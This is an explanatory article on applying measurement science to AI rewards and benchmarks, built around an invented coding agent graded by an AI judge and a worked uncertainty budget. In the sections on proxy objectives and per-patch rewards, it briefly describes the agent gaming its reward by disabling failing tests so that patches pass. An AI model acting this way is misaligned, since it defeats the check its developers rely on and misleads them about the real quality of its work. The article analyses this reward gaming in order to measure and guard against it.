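# Tolerances, Uncertainty Budgets and Reference Standards for AI Objectives and Evaluations

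## The basic ideas: measurement, tolerance and proxy objectives

Metrology is the science of measurement and its application. It covers defining units, maintaining measurement standards, and methods for estimating how far a result may be from the true value. Developers of AI systems also depend on measurements. During training, a program adjusts a model to raise a number called the reward, and after training, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) gives the model a score. Engineers have routine ways to state how wrong a measurement may be and how much error its users can accept, but rewards and scores usually come with neither statement.

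### A shaft and its drawing

A drawing specifies a steel shaft 20.00 mm in diameter, plus or minus 0.05 mm. An inspector measures the finished shaft with a micrometer and records 20.03 mm, plus or minus 0.01 mm. The 0.05 mm is a tolerance. The designer chose it based on how thick or thin the shaft could be and still turn properly in its bearing, so any diameter from 19.95 to 20.05 mm is acceptable. The 0.01 mm is an uncertainty, which depends on the micrometer, the room temperature and the inspector's technique. A better micrometer would reduce the uncertainty but would not change the tolerance.

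*An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* (Piano, 2026) defines error as the measured value minus the true value. If the shaft's true diameter is 20.034 mm, the inspector's error is −0.004 mm, but the inspector cannot know that without knowing the true diameter. Uncertainty describes how large the unknown error could be. The 0.03 mm by which the shaft exceeds its nominal size is a property of the shaft that the drawing allows, not a measurement error.

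Piano also distinguishes random errors, which vary from one reading to the next, from systematic errors, which shift every reading in the same direction. Averaging many readings reduces the random error but not the systematic error. For example, if a micrometer's zero has shifted so that every reading is too high, the average will be too high as well. The inspector can find the shift only by measuring something whose size is already known.

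The decision is easy for the reading of 20.03 mm because the whole interval from 20.02 to 20.04 mm lies inside the tolerance. A reading of 20.045 mm would give an interval from 20.035 to 20.055 mm, which is partly outside the tolerance, and the inspector would need an agreed rule for such cases.

### The official vocabulary

The third edition of the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (VIM), published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) in 2008, defines the measurand as the "quantity intended to be measured" (entry *2.3 measurand*). The second edition had "subject to measurement" instead. The change matters because the quantity an instrument measures may differ from the quantity someone wants. In JCGM's example, the measurand is the length of a steel rod at 20 °C, but the rod is in a room at 23 °C, so even a perfect reading of its present length is a reading of the wrong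 quantity. The extra three degrees lengthen a 20 mm shaft by less than a thousandth of a millimetre, but they lengthen a one-metre rod by about 0.035 mm, which has to be corrected for. A usable definition of a measurand therefore includes conditions such as temperature.

Metrologists express uncertainty as a standard deviation, the usual statistical measure of spread, and call it the standard uncertainty, *u*. They calculate it from an uncertainty budget, a table of the recognised sources of error and their sizes. Multiplying *u* by a coverage factor *k* gives the expanded uncertainty, *U* = *k* × *u*. Most engineers use *k* = 2, according to Piano. This covers about 95% of cases when the errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. The inspector's 0.01 mm is an expanded uncertainty with *k* = 2, so *u* is 0.005 mm. If *k* were not stated, a reader could not tell whether 0.01 mm was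 *u* or 2*u*.

The definition of measurement uncertainty is less settled than the practice. The minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) record a proposal to redefine it as the "doubt about the value of the measurand" that remains after measuring. The committee's two working groups could not agree on the proposal, and the group that drafts the vocabulary kept the older, mathematical definition in its text for the fourth edition.

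JCGM defines calibration as two steps. A technician first compares an instrument's readings with the values of a measurement standard, under specified conditions and with uncertainties for both. The technician then uses that comparison to turn later readings into results. If a gauge block, a steel block of certified length, is 20.000 mm long and the micrometer reads 20.002 mm, the technician subtracts 0.002 mm from later readings near 20 mm. The correction applies only to the range and conditions of the comparison, so an inspector can't rely on it for a shaft that has just come out of a furnace.

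The gauge block is the reference standard here. Its value came from comparison with a better block, whose value came from a comparison closer to the definition of the metre. A result is traceable when an unbroken, documented chain of calibrations connects it to a reference, with each calibration adding to the uncertainty. The chain may end only at certain kinds of reference. *What metrological traceability is and what it is not* (Theodorsson, 2022) gives a short list of them, which includes the definition of an SI unit and the certified value of a reference material. A traceable result may still be too uncertain for its purpose or contain mistakes, as JCGM's entry *2.41 metrological traceability* warns.

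### A coding agent and its judge

An invented example applies these terms to AI. A company is training a coding agent, a language model that reads a bug report and writes a patch (a proposed change to a program's code). The company wants patches that the project's maintainers, who decide what enters the code, would merge. The true objective is the share of patches they would merge. Maintainers have little time, so the company has a second language model, the AI judge, accept or reject each patch. The share that the judge accepts is the proxy, which the company computes and optimizes in place of the true objective.

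The agent's policy describes its behaviour by assigning a probability to every patch it might write for a given bug report. In reinforcement learning, the agent writes many patches and receives a reward of 1 for each accepted patch and 0 for each rejected one. The training program adjusts the model so that patches like the rewarded ones become more probable. The maintainers take no part in this training. The reference policy is the agent's policy before the training started.

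The company tests the reference policy on 500 tasks, with one patch for each. The judge accepts 300 of the 500 patches, a score of 60%. Maintainers then read a random sample of 200 of these patches without seeing the judge's verdicts.

| | Maintainers would merge | Maintainers would not merge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Judge rejects | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

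On this sample the judge accepts 60% and the maintainers would merge 50%, so the judge's score is ten percentage points too high. Sampling more tasks would not remove this error. A metrologist would call it a systematic error and subtract it from the score.

The 30 patches in the upper right of the table affect training as well as testing, because each earns the same reward as a patch that a maintainer would merge. The proxy and the true objective can rise together while the agent is learning to fix bugs, but they may diverge if it also learns whatever made those 30 patches pass. Over-optimization is the stage at which further gains in the judge's acceptance rate lower the share of patches that maintainers would merge. By then, the ten-point correction may no longer hold, because it came from the reference policy's patches.

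It is useful, then, to know how far training has moved the agent from the policy on which the company checked the judge. Two statistical measures are common. Take a patch that the new policy has produced, and divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of the logarithm of that ratio over the new policy's patches. The chi-squared divergence is the average of the ratio itself, minus one. In symbols, with *p* for the new policy and *q* for the reference policy:

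KL = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*)  and  χ² = Σ *p*(*p*/*q*) − 1

Both are zero when the two policies are identical, but the chi-squared divergence gives more weight to behaviour that used to be rare. Suppose the reference policy switches off a failing test in 1% of its patches, the trained policy does so in 50%, and nothing else about the patches has changed. The KL divergence is then about 1.6 and the chi-squared divergence about 24. If the reference policy had done so in only 1 in 10,000 patches, the KL divergence would be about 3.9 and the chi-squared divergence about 2,500. Neither is strictly a distance, because swapping the two policies changes the result. A large value means that the agent now often does things that were rare or absent in the sample the maintainers read, not that it has become worse. A divergence budget is an upper limit on one of these two divergences.

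### What a calibration certificate has and a benchmark lacks

JCGM's note on traceability lists the elements that the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation looks for in a traceable result. The list becomes a checklist for the documents that usually accompany a reward or a benchmark if we add the measurand at the top and the tolerance, which belongs on the drawing, at the bottom.

| Item | Micrometer and shaft | Typical reward or benchmark |
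|---|---|---|
| Measurand | Diameter at 20 °C | A broad name such as "coding ability"; conditions of use mostly missing |
| Procedure | Documented method | Often present: tasks, prompts, scoring rule, judge model |
| Uncertainty | *U* = 0.01 mm, *k* = 2 | Often missing; where present, usually the sampling error alone |
| Chain to a standard | Gauge block, better block, metre | Human labels or an AI judge, rarely with an uncertainty of their own |
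| Competence | Accredited laboratory | The developer or the benchmark's authors |
| Calibration interval | Date and period for recalibration | Release date, seldom an expiry date |
| Tolerance | ±0.05 mm, on the drawing | Rarely stated |

AI developers do best on the procedure row. A specification of the coding agent's reward would normally contain the judge's name and version, its prompt, and the rule that turns a verdict into a 1 or a 0, so another team could rerun it. But that team could not learn from the specification that the judge is ten points too generous, whose patches were used to establish this, or whether a ten-point error matters.

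In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Steed and Bergman observe that many evaluators do not state precisely what they measured and that some reports omit error bars. On tolerance, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) find in *Reality Check* that benchmarks help regulators and buyers set minimum thresholds but rarely define adequate performance for a given setting.

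Traceability to the SI, one item on the accreditation list, is mostly a distraction for AI. The share of patches that maintainers would merge is one count divided by another, so it doesn't depend on the kilogram or the metre. JCGM's entry *2.1 measurement* expressly includes counting entities but excludes nominal properties, which only sort things into classes. On that reading, a single verdict of accept or reject is a classification, while the share is a measurement. The draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026) adds a chapter on classifications, with terms for their uncertainty and traceability. The harder problem for the coding agent is defining "would merge", which means specifying which maintainers decide, how much time they have and which project rules they apply.

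### Proposals to bring metrology to AI

In *Metrology for AI*, Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019) asked researchers to treat a benchmark as a measuring instrument and to report its precision and its resolution, the smallest difference it can detect. Their test case was WS353, a set of 353 word pairs that 13 to 16 people had rated for similarity from 0 to 10. The ratings of four published systems had rank correlations of 0.739, 0.784, 0.810 and 0.841 with the average human rating. When Welty and colleagues compared each system with individual raters instead, each system's correlations spanned a range of about 0.4, and none of the six pairwise tests found a significant difference between systems.

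That test may be too pessimistic. All four sets of correlations come from the same raters, so a paired comparison, which cancels the differences between raters, might have distinguished the systems. A second experiment partly supports this. When Welty and colleagues twice had new people rate the same words, the four systems kept their order both times, but the best system's score fell from 0.841 to 0.748 in one rerun and 0.670 in the other. The ranking was more stable than the statistics suggested, but the scores, which any pass mark depends on, were much less stable.

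Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) brought tolerance into the discussion with *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, which argued that static benchmarks become saturated without giving any confidence in the "deployment tolerances" of systems built on language models. They called for a separate profession of "model metrology", whose members would build tests for one narrow use at a time, generate fresh test cases, and let customers add their own constraints. They cited the Air Canada chatbot, which promised a customer a bereavement discount that did not exist and that the airline then had to honour. A test written from the airline's own policy could have revealed that failure, which high marks on general benchmarks did not. Saxon and colleagues did not propose a numerical form for a tolerance, and the idea has not yet been developed into a method.

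In CAISI's list of open questions, Keller and colleagues ask how evaluators should identify, quantify and communicate the sources of uncertainty in an evaluation, how well tests before deployment predict behaviour after it, and what good practice would be for validating an AI judge. The coding company faces the last of these questions. In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) argues that AI evaluation makes little use of metrology and sketches a formal theory of measurement for it. In *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) offers its experience with uncertainty and traceability, but expects other bodies to do the continuing certification of AI products. The JCGM group responsible for uncertainty guidance held a workshop on AI in November 2025 and concluded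 that metrology and AI first need a shared terminology.

Welty, Saxon and CAISI's staff all wrote about evaluation, where an uncertainty statement is easier to produce than it is for a reward. The coding company could produce a rough one for its evaluation from its 200 reviewed patches, because the patches the maintainers read and the patches the score describes came from the same unchanged agent. A reward needs a statement that stays true while training on that reward changes what the agent writes. The statement would have to cover patches the agent has not yet written, including kinds the maintainers may never have seen.

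## Building an uncertainty budget for a score

In 1977 the International Committee for Weights and Measures, which oversees the metric system, asked for a common way to express uncertainty because laboratories had not agreed on one. Of the 32 national laboratories sent a questionnaire, 21 replied. Almost all wanted a shared procedure, but they disagreed about what it should be. The resulting procedure is in JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), known to metrologists as the GUM, after its subtitle *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement*.

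A user of the GUM first defines the measurand and writes a formula, the measurement model, connecting it to quantities the user can observe or estimate. The user then assigns each input a value and a standard uncertainty, combines the uncertainties, and multiplies the total by a coverage factor. Finally, the user reports the result in enough detail for someone else to repeat the calculation.

The coding company can follow the same steps. It has since replaced the language model behind its agent with a stronger one and kept the same AI judge. The new agent, before any training, is the reference policy. It writes patches for 400 tasks, and the judge accepts 280 of them, or 70%. The agent also writes 200 patches for other tasks of the same kind. The judge assesses these too, and a panel of three maintainers decides by majority vote which ones it would merge.

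| | Maintainers would merge | Maintainers would not merge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 113 | 27 | 140 |
| Judge rejects | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Total | 128 | 72 | 200 |

The judge accepts 70% of the 200 patches and the panel would merge 64%, so the correction is −0.06.

### Two meanings of a 70% score

A score of 70% can describe the agent's record on these 400 tasks or estimate its performance on all tasks of the same kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST report AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the questions that could have been in the set.

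The choice changes the uncertainty even though the data stay the same. Suppose the agent attempts each of *n* tasks *R* times. Its results vary between tasks, because some are harder than others, with variance σ_b². They also vary between attempts at the same task, with average variance σ_w². Then:

*u*²(benchmark accuracy) = σ_w²/(*nR*)

*u*²(generalized accuracy) = σ_b²/*n* + σ_w²/(*nR*)

Differences in task difficulty add no uncertainty to benchmark accuracy, because the set of tasks is fixed. With one attempt per task and a 70% acceptance rate, the variance between tasks and the variance between repeated attempts at the same task add up to 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. If a third of that came from repeated attempts, the standard uncertainty would be 0.013 for benchmark accuracy and 0.023 for generalized accuracy. The company would have to run some tasks more than once to find out the true split.

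Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues evaluated 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning problems) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). Evaluators commonly divide the standard deviation of the question scores by √*n*. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, this gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy (accuracy on similar questions) but a much too wide interval for benchmark accuracy (accuracy on the benchmark's own questions). Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark's questions even when there is only weak evidence that they differ on similar ones.

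The NIST team also fitted generalized linear mixed models. These models express the log-odds of a correct answer as a sum of terms, such as the language model's ability and the question's difficulty, and treat the difficulties as random draws from a distribution. On GPQA-Diamond, they gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the questions, some of which an evaluator can check against the data.

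The fitted models also separate the variance between questions from the variance between runs. A group of language models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. On the table task, results varied less between runs of the same question but more between questions. An evaluator would therefore gain more from adding questions on the table task and from repeating runs on the fallacies task.

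The coding company wants to know about future bug reports, so it chooses generalized accuracy. JCGM advises defining a measurand only as fully as the required accuracy demands. A one-metre steel bar measured to the nearest millimetre, for example, needs no stated temperature. Maintainers differ in strictness by several percentage points, which is enough to matter here, so the company also has to specify whose opinion counts. It defines its measurand as the share of patches for bug reports like these that a qualified maintainer of the project would merge after an ordinary review.

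### Writing the measurement model

The company's model is a sum of four inputs:

*Y* = *p* + *c* + *m* + *w*

Here *p* is the judge's acceptance rate, 0.70, and *c* is the correction, −0.06. The input *m* allows for the possibility that other maintainers would be stricter or more lenient than the panel. The input *w* allows for the effect of an engineer rewording the judge's prompt after the comparison with the panel and before the main test. The company has no reason to expect either effect to be positive rather than negative, so it estimates both as zero, but it includes them in the formula because their uncertainties are not zero. The result is 0.70 − 0.06 = 0.64.

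Simply adding a correction works here because the same agent wrote both batches of patches, for the same kind of task. The correction of −0.10 from the company's old agent would have been wrong, even though the judge is the same. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain why. Let θ be the true share of good patches. The judge's sensitivity *q*₁ is the share of good patches that it accepts, and its specificity *q*₀ is the share of bad patches that it rejects. The judge's expected score is then

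*p* = θ*q*₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀)

On the old agent's patches, the judge had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. With those rates, it overstates the score by 10 points when half the patches are good, but by only about 4 points when 64% are good, because there are fewer bad patches for it to accept by mistake. When 75% are good, wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected patches cancel out, and above that the judge's score is too low.

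Lee and colleagues recommend solving the equation for θ, a correction that Rogan and Gladen proposed in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1)/(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

On the new agent's patches, the judge's sensitivity is 113/128, or 0.88, and its specificity is 45/72, or 0.625, so the Rogan–Gladen formula gives 0.64 again. The two corrections agree because the judge accepted 70% of both batches. If it had accepted 80% of the 400 test patches, the additive correction would have given 0.74 and the Rogan–Gladen correction 0.84.

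The Rogan–Gladen formula remains valid when the proportion of good patches changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case where they did not. Fiedler had AI judges grade the answers of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and measured each judge's quality by *J* = *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. On mathematics questions, one judge, Gemma 4 31B, had a *J* of 0.64 for the first model's answers and 0.67 for the second's. On biology questions, the values were 0.18 and 0.53. In one case, using the same calibration for both models reversed the comparison, so that the corrected result favoured the less accurate model with high confidence. A company that changes its agent therefore needs at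 least some new human verdicts to check that the old calibration still applies.

### Putting a number on each input

JCGM divides the methods for finding a standard uncertainty into two types. Type A evaluation uses statistical analysis of repeated observations, and Type B uses any other knowledge, such as a certificate, a manufacturer's specification or professional experience. The types refer to how the uncertainty was found and do not correspond to "random" and "systematic". Type A is not always more reliable, because a standard deviation calculated from only ten observations is itself uncertain by about 24%, and a well-informed judgement can be just as reliable.

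*Task sampling.* This is a Type A evaluation. The standard uncertainty of a 70% rate on 400 tasks is √(0.70 × 0.30/400) = 0.023.

The uncertainty of the judge correction is also Type A. The company gives each of the 200 compared patches a value of −1 if only the judge accepts it, +1 if only the maintainers would merge it, and 0 if they agree. There are 27 values of −1 and 15 of +1, so the correction is the average, −12/200 = −0.06. The standard deviation of the 200 values is 0.454, and dividing it by √200 gives a standard uncertainty of 0.032.

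*Choice of maintainers.* The same panel decided all 200 patches, so the data don't show how another panel would have decided. The company makes a Type B evaluation instead. Based on past code reviews, it believes that another panel's merge rate could be up to five percentage points higher or lower, with all values in that range equally likely. JCGM's rule for such limits is to divide the half-width, here 0.05, by √3. That gives 0.029, which the company rounds up to 0.030.

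*Prompt wording.* In a trial on old patches, rewording the judge's prompt without changing the instructions typically moved the acceptance rate by about one percentage point, so the company enters 0.010. If the engineer had used the same prompt for both batches, the correction would already have included the effect of its wording, and the company could have dropped this row.

The budget cannot include a row for an effect that nobody has recognised, and JCGM adds that uncertainty is not meant to cover blunders such as recording the wrong number.

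### Combining the inputs and reporting the result

The general formula for the combined standard uncertainty *u*_c of a result *y* is

*u*_c²(*y*) = Σ *c*ᵢ²*u*²(*x*ᵢ) + 2 Σ *c*ᵢ*c*ⱼ*u*(*x*ᵢ)*u*(*x*ⱼ)*r*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

with the second sum running over all pairs of different inputs. Each *c*ᵢ is a sensitivity coefficient, the partial derivative ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ of the measurement model. It is the amount by which the result changes when input *x*ᵢ changes by one unit. The correlation *r* lies between −1 and +1. When the inputs are independent the second sum is zero, and *u*_c is the square root of the sum of the squares.

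In the company's model every input is simply added, so all four coefficients are 1.

| Source | Type | Standard uncertainty | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task sampling | A | 0.023 | 21% |
| Judge correction | A | 0.032 | 40% |
| Choice of maintainers | B | 0.030 | 35% |
| Prompt wording | A | 0.010 | 4% |
| Combined | | 0.050 | 100% |

The Rogan–Gladen formula magnifies errors in the acceptance rate *p*. The derivative of θ with respect to *p* is 1/*J*, and *J* is 0.51 for this judge, so an error of one point in the acceptance rate becomes an error of about two points in the result. Task sampling and judge calibration together would then contribute about 0.070, against 0.039 with the additive correction. That is a large increase in uncertainty to accept for protection against a change in the mix of patches that the company has no reason to expect.

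The correlation term is zero in this budget because the company calculated *p* and *c* from different patches. Suppose it had instead saved money by showing the panel 200 of the 400 test patches. If those 200 happened to include unusually many that the judge wrongly accepts, *p* would come out too high and *c* too negative, so the two errors would partly cancel. With the company's numbers, the correlation would be about −0.32, and including it would lower the combined uncertainty from 0.050 to 0.046.

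The company can report that a qualified maintainer would merge 0.64 ± 0.10 of the agent's patches on bug reports of this kind, where ±0.10 is the expanded uncertainty with a coverage factor of *k* = 2 and a coverage of roughly 95%. The report should also define the measurand, list the four rows and explain how the company obtained each of them. JCGM's test for such a report is whether somebody could update the result if new data appeared. JCGM avoids the term "confidence interval" for a result like this one, because the term has a strict statistical meaning and the row for the choice of maintainers rests on judgement.

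The company can also use the budget to decide what to do next. If it ran 40,000 test tasks instead of 400, the sampling uncertainty would nearly vanish, but the combined uncertainty would fall only to 0.045. Having the panel read another 200 patches would achieve the same improvement. Lee and colleagues point out that AI verdicts cost so little that the test set can grow almost without limit, after which the width of their interval depends only on the number of human verdicts. To use those human verdicts well, they suggest starting with a pilot of about ten good and ten bad responses, seeing which type the judge gets wrong more often, and then collecting more of the type that contributes more to the uncertainty.

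In this example the judge's verdicts on the 400 patches actually make the estimate worse. The panel's 200 verdicts alone would give 0.64 with a sampling uncertainty of 0.034, while the first two rows of the budget combine to 0.039. The reason is that the judge disagrees with the panel on 42 patches in 200, which adds more noise than the extra tasks remove. Fiedler tested a method called PPI++ that deals with this by giving the judge less weight:

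*Y* = (human rate) + λ × (judge's rate on the test set − judge's rate on the calibration set)

The additive correction is the case λ = 1. With the company's numbers, the best λ is about 0.37, which reduces the uncertainty to 0.031. An evaluator who only wanted the merge rate should use that value. The company keeps λ = 1 because it plans to train on the judge's verdicts and wants to know how wrong they are.

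### Two common mistakes

Many evaluators include only the sampling row of the budget. If the company did this, it would publish 0.70 ± 0.05, an interval (0.65 to 0.75) that excludes its best estimate of 0.64. If it applied the correction but left out the other uncertainties, it would publish 0.64 ± 0.05, which is centred correctly but half as wide as it should be.

Some published benchmarks report less than a full uncertainty budget. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, notes that the coding benchmark SWE-bench reports scores without intervals, and that several other benchmarks count only the variation between repeated runs on the same tasks. One of these is Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line work. Its published intervals separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard.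 When Messing recalculated the intervals to include the choice of tasks and of the harness (the software that connects a model to its tools), they overlapped for all 16 pairs.

The opposite mistake is to count the same error twice. A cautious reviewer at the company might notice the 42 disagreements between judge and panel and add a row for "judge unreliability", also worth 0.032, which would raise the expanded uncertainty to 0.12. But the company calculated the correction and its uncertainty from those same 42 disagreements, so the new row adds no information. A cruder version is to subtract the 0.06 and also enter it as an uncertainty "to be safe", which gives ±0.16. JCGM warns against both double-counting and enlarging an uncertainty to stand in for a correction. An inflated interval could lead the company to reject a good agent or pay for human reviews it does not need.

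### Why more test items do not remove a judge's error

A lenient judge is lenient on the first patch and on the four-hundredth. If *b* is the judge's bias and *e*ᵢ is the rest of the error on item *i*, the error of the average score is *b* plus the average of the *e*ᵢ. With *N* items and *M* judges drawn from a larger pool, and ignoring other effects, the variance is

σ_b²/*M* + σ_e²/*N*

Only the second term shrinks as *N* grows.

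JCGM gives an example of the same effect from electrical engineering. A technician calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against one standard resistor whose uncertainty is 0.1 ohm, then connects them in series. Treating the ten errors as independent gives an uncertainty of 0.32 ohm for the total resistance. The correct uncertainty is 1 ohm, because an error in the standard shifts all ten values in the same direction.

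Even a weak correlation matters when there are many items. If every pair of errors has correlation *r* and each error has variance *s*², the general formula gives the variance of the average as *s*²[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]/*N*. For 400 verdicts with *s*² = 0.21, a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard uncertainty from 0.023 to 0.051. Adding more verdicts would not bring it below 0.046.

In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) measured how much the judge can contribute to a score's uncertainty. Three language models each answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, ten times, and five AI judges scored every conversation from 1 to 10. When a single judge scores one answer to each question, differences between judges account for more than 94% of the variance of the benchmark score. For GPT-5.2, one of the three models, the published variances imply that the score's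 standard deviation would fall only from 0.60 points with 80 questions to 0.58 with infinitely many. The choice of judge also changed the rankings, with Qwen 2.5 7B coming first when it judged its own answers, although the other judges considered it the weakest of the three.

As a remedy, Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the judges so that each one scores an equal share of the answers. This costs no more than using a single judge, and the differences between the judges cancel. But the calculation defines the true score as the average over the whole pool of judges, so rotation would not remove an error that all five shared, such as being too generous to long answers.

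Messing decomposed the variance in more detail, using a crossed design in which every item is tested under every combination of the other factors. The main test used AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Four AI systems responded to 36 prompts, and Messing removed three refusals, leaving 141 responses. Three AI judges assessed the responses under five wordings of the judging prompt, at several temperature settings (which control the randomness of the output) and with eight repetitions. Messing then used a mixed model to estimate how much each factor and each pair of factors contributed to the variance of the final score.

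| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Overall differences between judges | 43.8% |
| Differences between items in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular items | 16.7% |
| Judges reacting differently to the prompt wording | 12.4% |
| Prompt wording by itself | under 0.5% |

The three sources that involve judges add up to 73% of the variance, and the figure stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing left out one judge at a time. A larger test set averages out disagreement about particular items, but not the overall differences between judges or their different reactions to the prompt. These last two sources make up 56% of the variance, so even an unlimited number of items would reduce the standard error by at most a quarter.

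In this safety test and a second test on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the corrected intervals were roughly two to three times as wide. Similarly, the sampling row in the coding company's budget is 54% smaller than the combined uncertainty. Messing also had three AI judges assess matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, and showed that the problem gets worse with more data. The target value was the average over all three judges and five prompts. With 2,000 comparisons, ordinary 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt contained that value only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the wrong number. The 78% measures how badly one configuration represents the others, not agreement with people.

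Knowing where the variance comes from lets an evaluator spend the same money better. For AILuminate, Messing projected that using three judges and three prompts would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of the basic design. Running every combination would cost 120 times as much and gain only another 5%. The best allocation was different for MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key and no need for a judge, where differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance. Repeating every call three times wasted most of the budget. Adding questions first and then prompt wordings roughly halved the error at the larger budgets, compared with asking each question once.

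The small share for prompt wording depends on what counts as a rewording. Messing excluded a fifth MMLU prompt that left out the instruction to answer with a letter. Without that instruction, many answers were cut off, and scoring the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%. The coding company's 0.010 for prompt wording likewise applies only to rewordings that don't change the judge's instructions or answer format.

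Messing's method measures how much judges differ, but not whether they are right. The coding company instead compared its judge directly with maintainers, so its budget has a row for the correction and none for the choice of judge. The choice of maintainers is now a source of uncertainty, as the choice of judge was, because the panel's strictness affects every verdict in the calibration. Having the same panel read more patches would not reduce the 0.030 in the correction row, but adding maintainers would.

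### From an average score to the reward for one patch

The budget describes an average over many patches, while in training the agent receives a separate reward for each patch. Most of the budget's rows have a counterpart for a single reward, but their sizes are very different.

Task sampling drops out of the budget because there is only one task. The correction of −0.06 becomes useless, because training depends on which patches earn more than others, and subtracting 0.06 from every reward doesn't change those comparisons. The company would need a correction that differs from patch to patch, but the table of 200 patches supports only a very coarse one. Maintainers would merge 81% of the patches that the judge accepts (113 of 140) and 25% of those that it rejects (15 of 60). Replacing the rewards of 1 and 0 with 0.81 and 0.25 would be more accurate, but all accepted patches would still earn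 the same amount, including the 27 that the maintainers would not merge. The standard uncertainty for one accepted patch is √(0.81 × 0.19), or about 0.4, compared with 0.05 for the average.

A finer correction would estimate the judge's error separately for different kinds of patch. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes such a method, which calibrates a judge group by group, but cautions that it may not protect groups missing from the calibration data.

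Maintainers and prompt wording also affect individual rewards, and they affect them more than the average score. A new wording might make the judge reject 20 patches that it used to accept and accept 20 others. The average score would stay the same, but 40 rewards would change. Similarly, in Messing's results, random variation between repeated verdicts was large for individual items but contributed less than 0.5% to the variance of the average.

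Several groups have worked on uncertainty for individual rewards in cases where developers train a reward model, a program that learns to predict human preferences from pairs of answers. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, derive a confidence interval for the reward of a single answer while allowing for differences between the people who compare answers. In their model, the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 0 is

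*P* = 1/(1 + exp(−σ(*r*₁ − *r*₀)))

where *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the true rewards and σ describes how reliably that person picks the better answer. If the rewards differ by 1, a person with σ = 1 chooses the better answer 73% of the time and a person with σ = 0.2 only 55% of the time. A negative σ describes someone who tends to choose the worse one. The method learns σ from information about each person together with the rewards, so that careless comparisons have less influence. This is the counterpart of the maintainers row, although it covers differences in reliability only. It assumes that everyone is judging the same underlying reward, which would not be true of two maintainers who want different things from a patch.

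The interval follows from the GUM's formula. Liu and colleagues treat the reward as a weighted sum, *r* = Σ θᵢφᵢ. The φᵢ are numerical features of the question and answer, taken from a language model, and the θᵢ are weights learned from the comparisons. The sensitivity coefficient of each weight is its feature φᵢ. The weights come from the same data and their errors are correlated, so the second sum in the formula is essential.

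With an interval for each reward, a developer can choose answers more cautiously. In best-of-*N* sampling, a model writes *N* answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest estimated reward. Liu and colleagues instead keep the answer whose interval has the highest lower end. Suppose one patch has a reward of 0.80 ± 0.30 and another has 0.72 ± 0.08. A developer using the usual rule would keep the first patch. Under the cautious rule, they would keep the second, because its interval starts at 0.64 and the first patch's starts at 0.50. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the cautious rule could improve on the usual one in a range of settings.

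These intervals account for the limited number of comparisons. The rarer an answer's features were in the data, the wider its interval. The intervals do not account for anything important that the features miss. A patch that disables a failing test will receive nearly the same reward, and nearly the same narrow interval, as a genuine repair if the features barely distinguish the two.

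## Tracing the score to a reference standard

The coding company checked its AI judge against a panel of three maintainers but did not check the panel against any other standard. It estimated the panel's uncertainty from past code reviews. A machine shop, by contrast, can rely on its gauge block because a chain of calibrations connects the block to the definition of the metre.

### From the metre to the shaft

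Since 1983 the metre has been the distance light travels in 1/299,792,458 of a second. A national institute such as NPL puts that definition into practice with a laser of known frequency, whose wavelength it uses to measure a steel gauge block. An accredited laboratory compares the shop's block with the institute's block. The shop then checks its micrometer against its own block, and the inspector measures the shaft. With plausible figures for each step, the uncertainty of a 20 mm length grows like this:

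| Link | Standard uncertainty added | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Institute measures its block by laser | 0.015 µm | 0.015 µm |
| Laboratory compares the shop's block with it | 0.040 µm | 0.043 µm |
| Shop checks the micrometer against its block | 1.5 µm | 1.5 µm |
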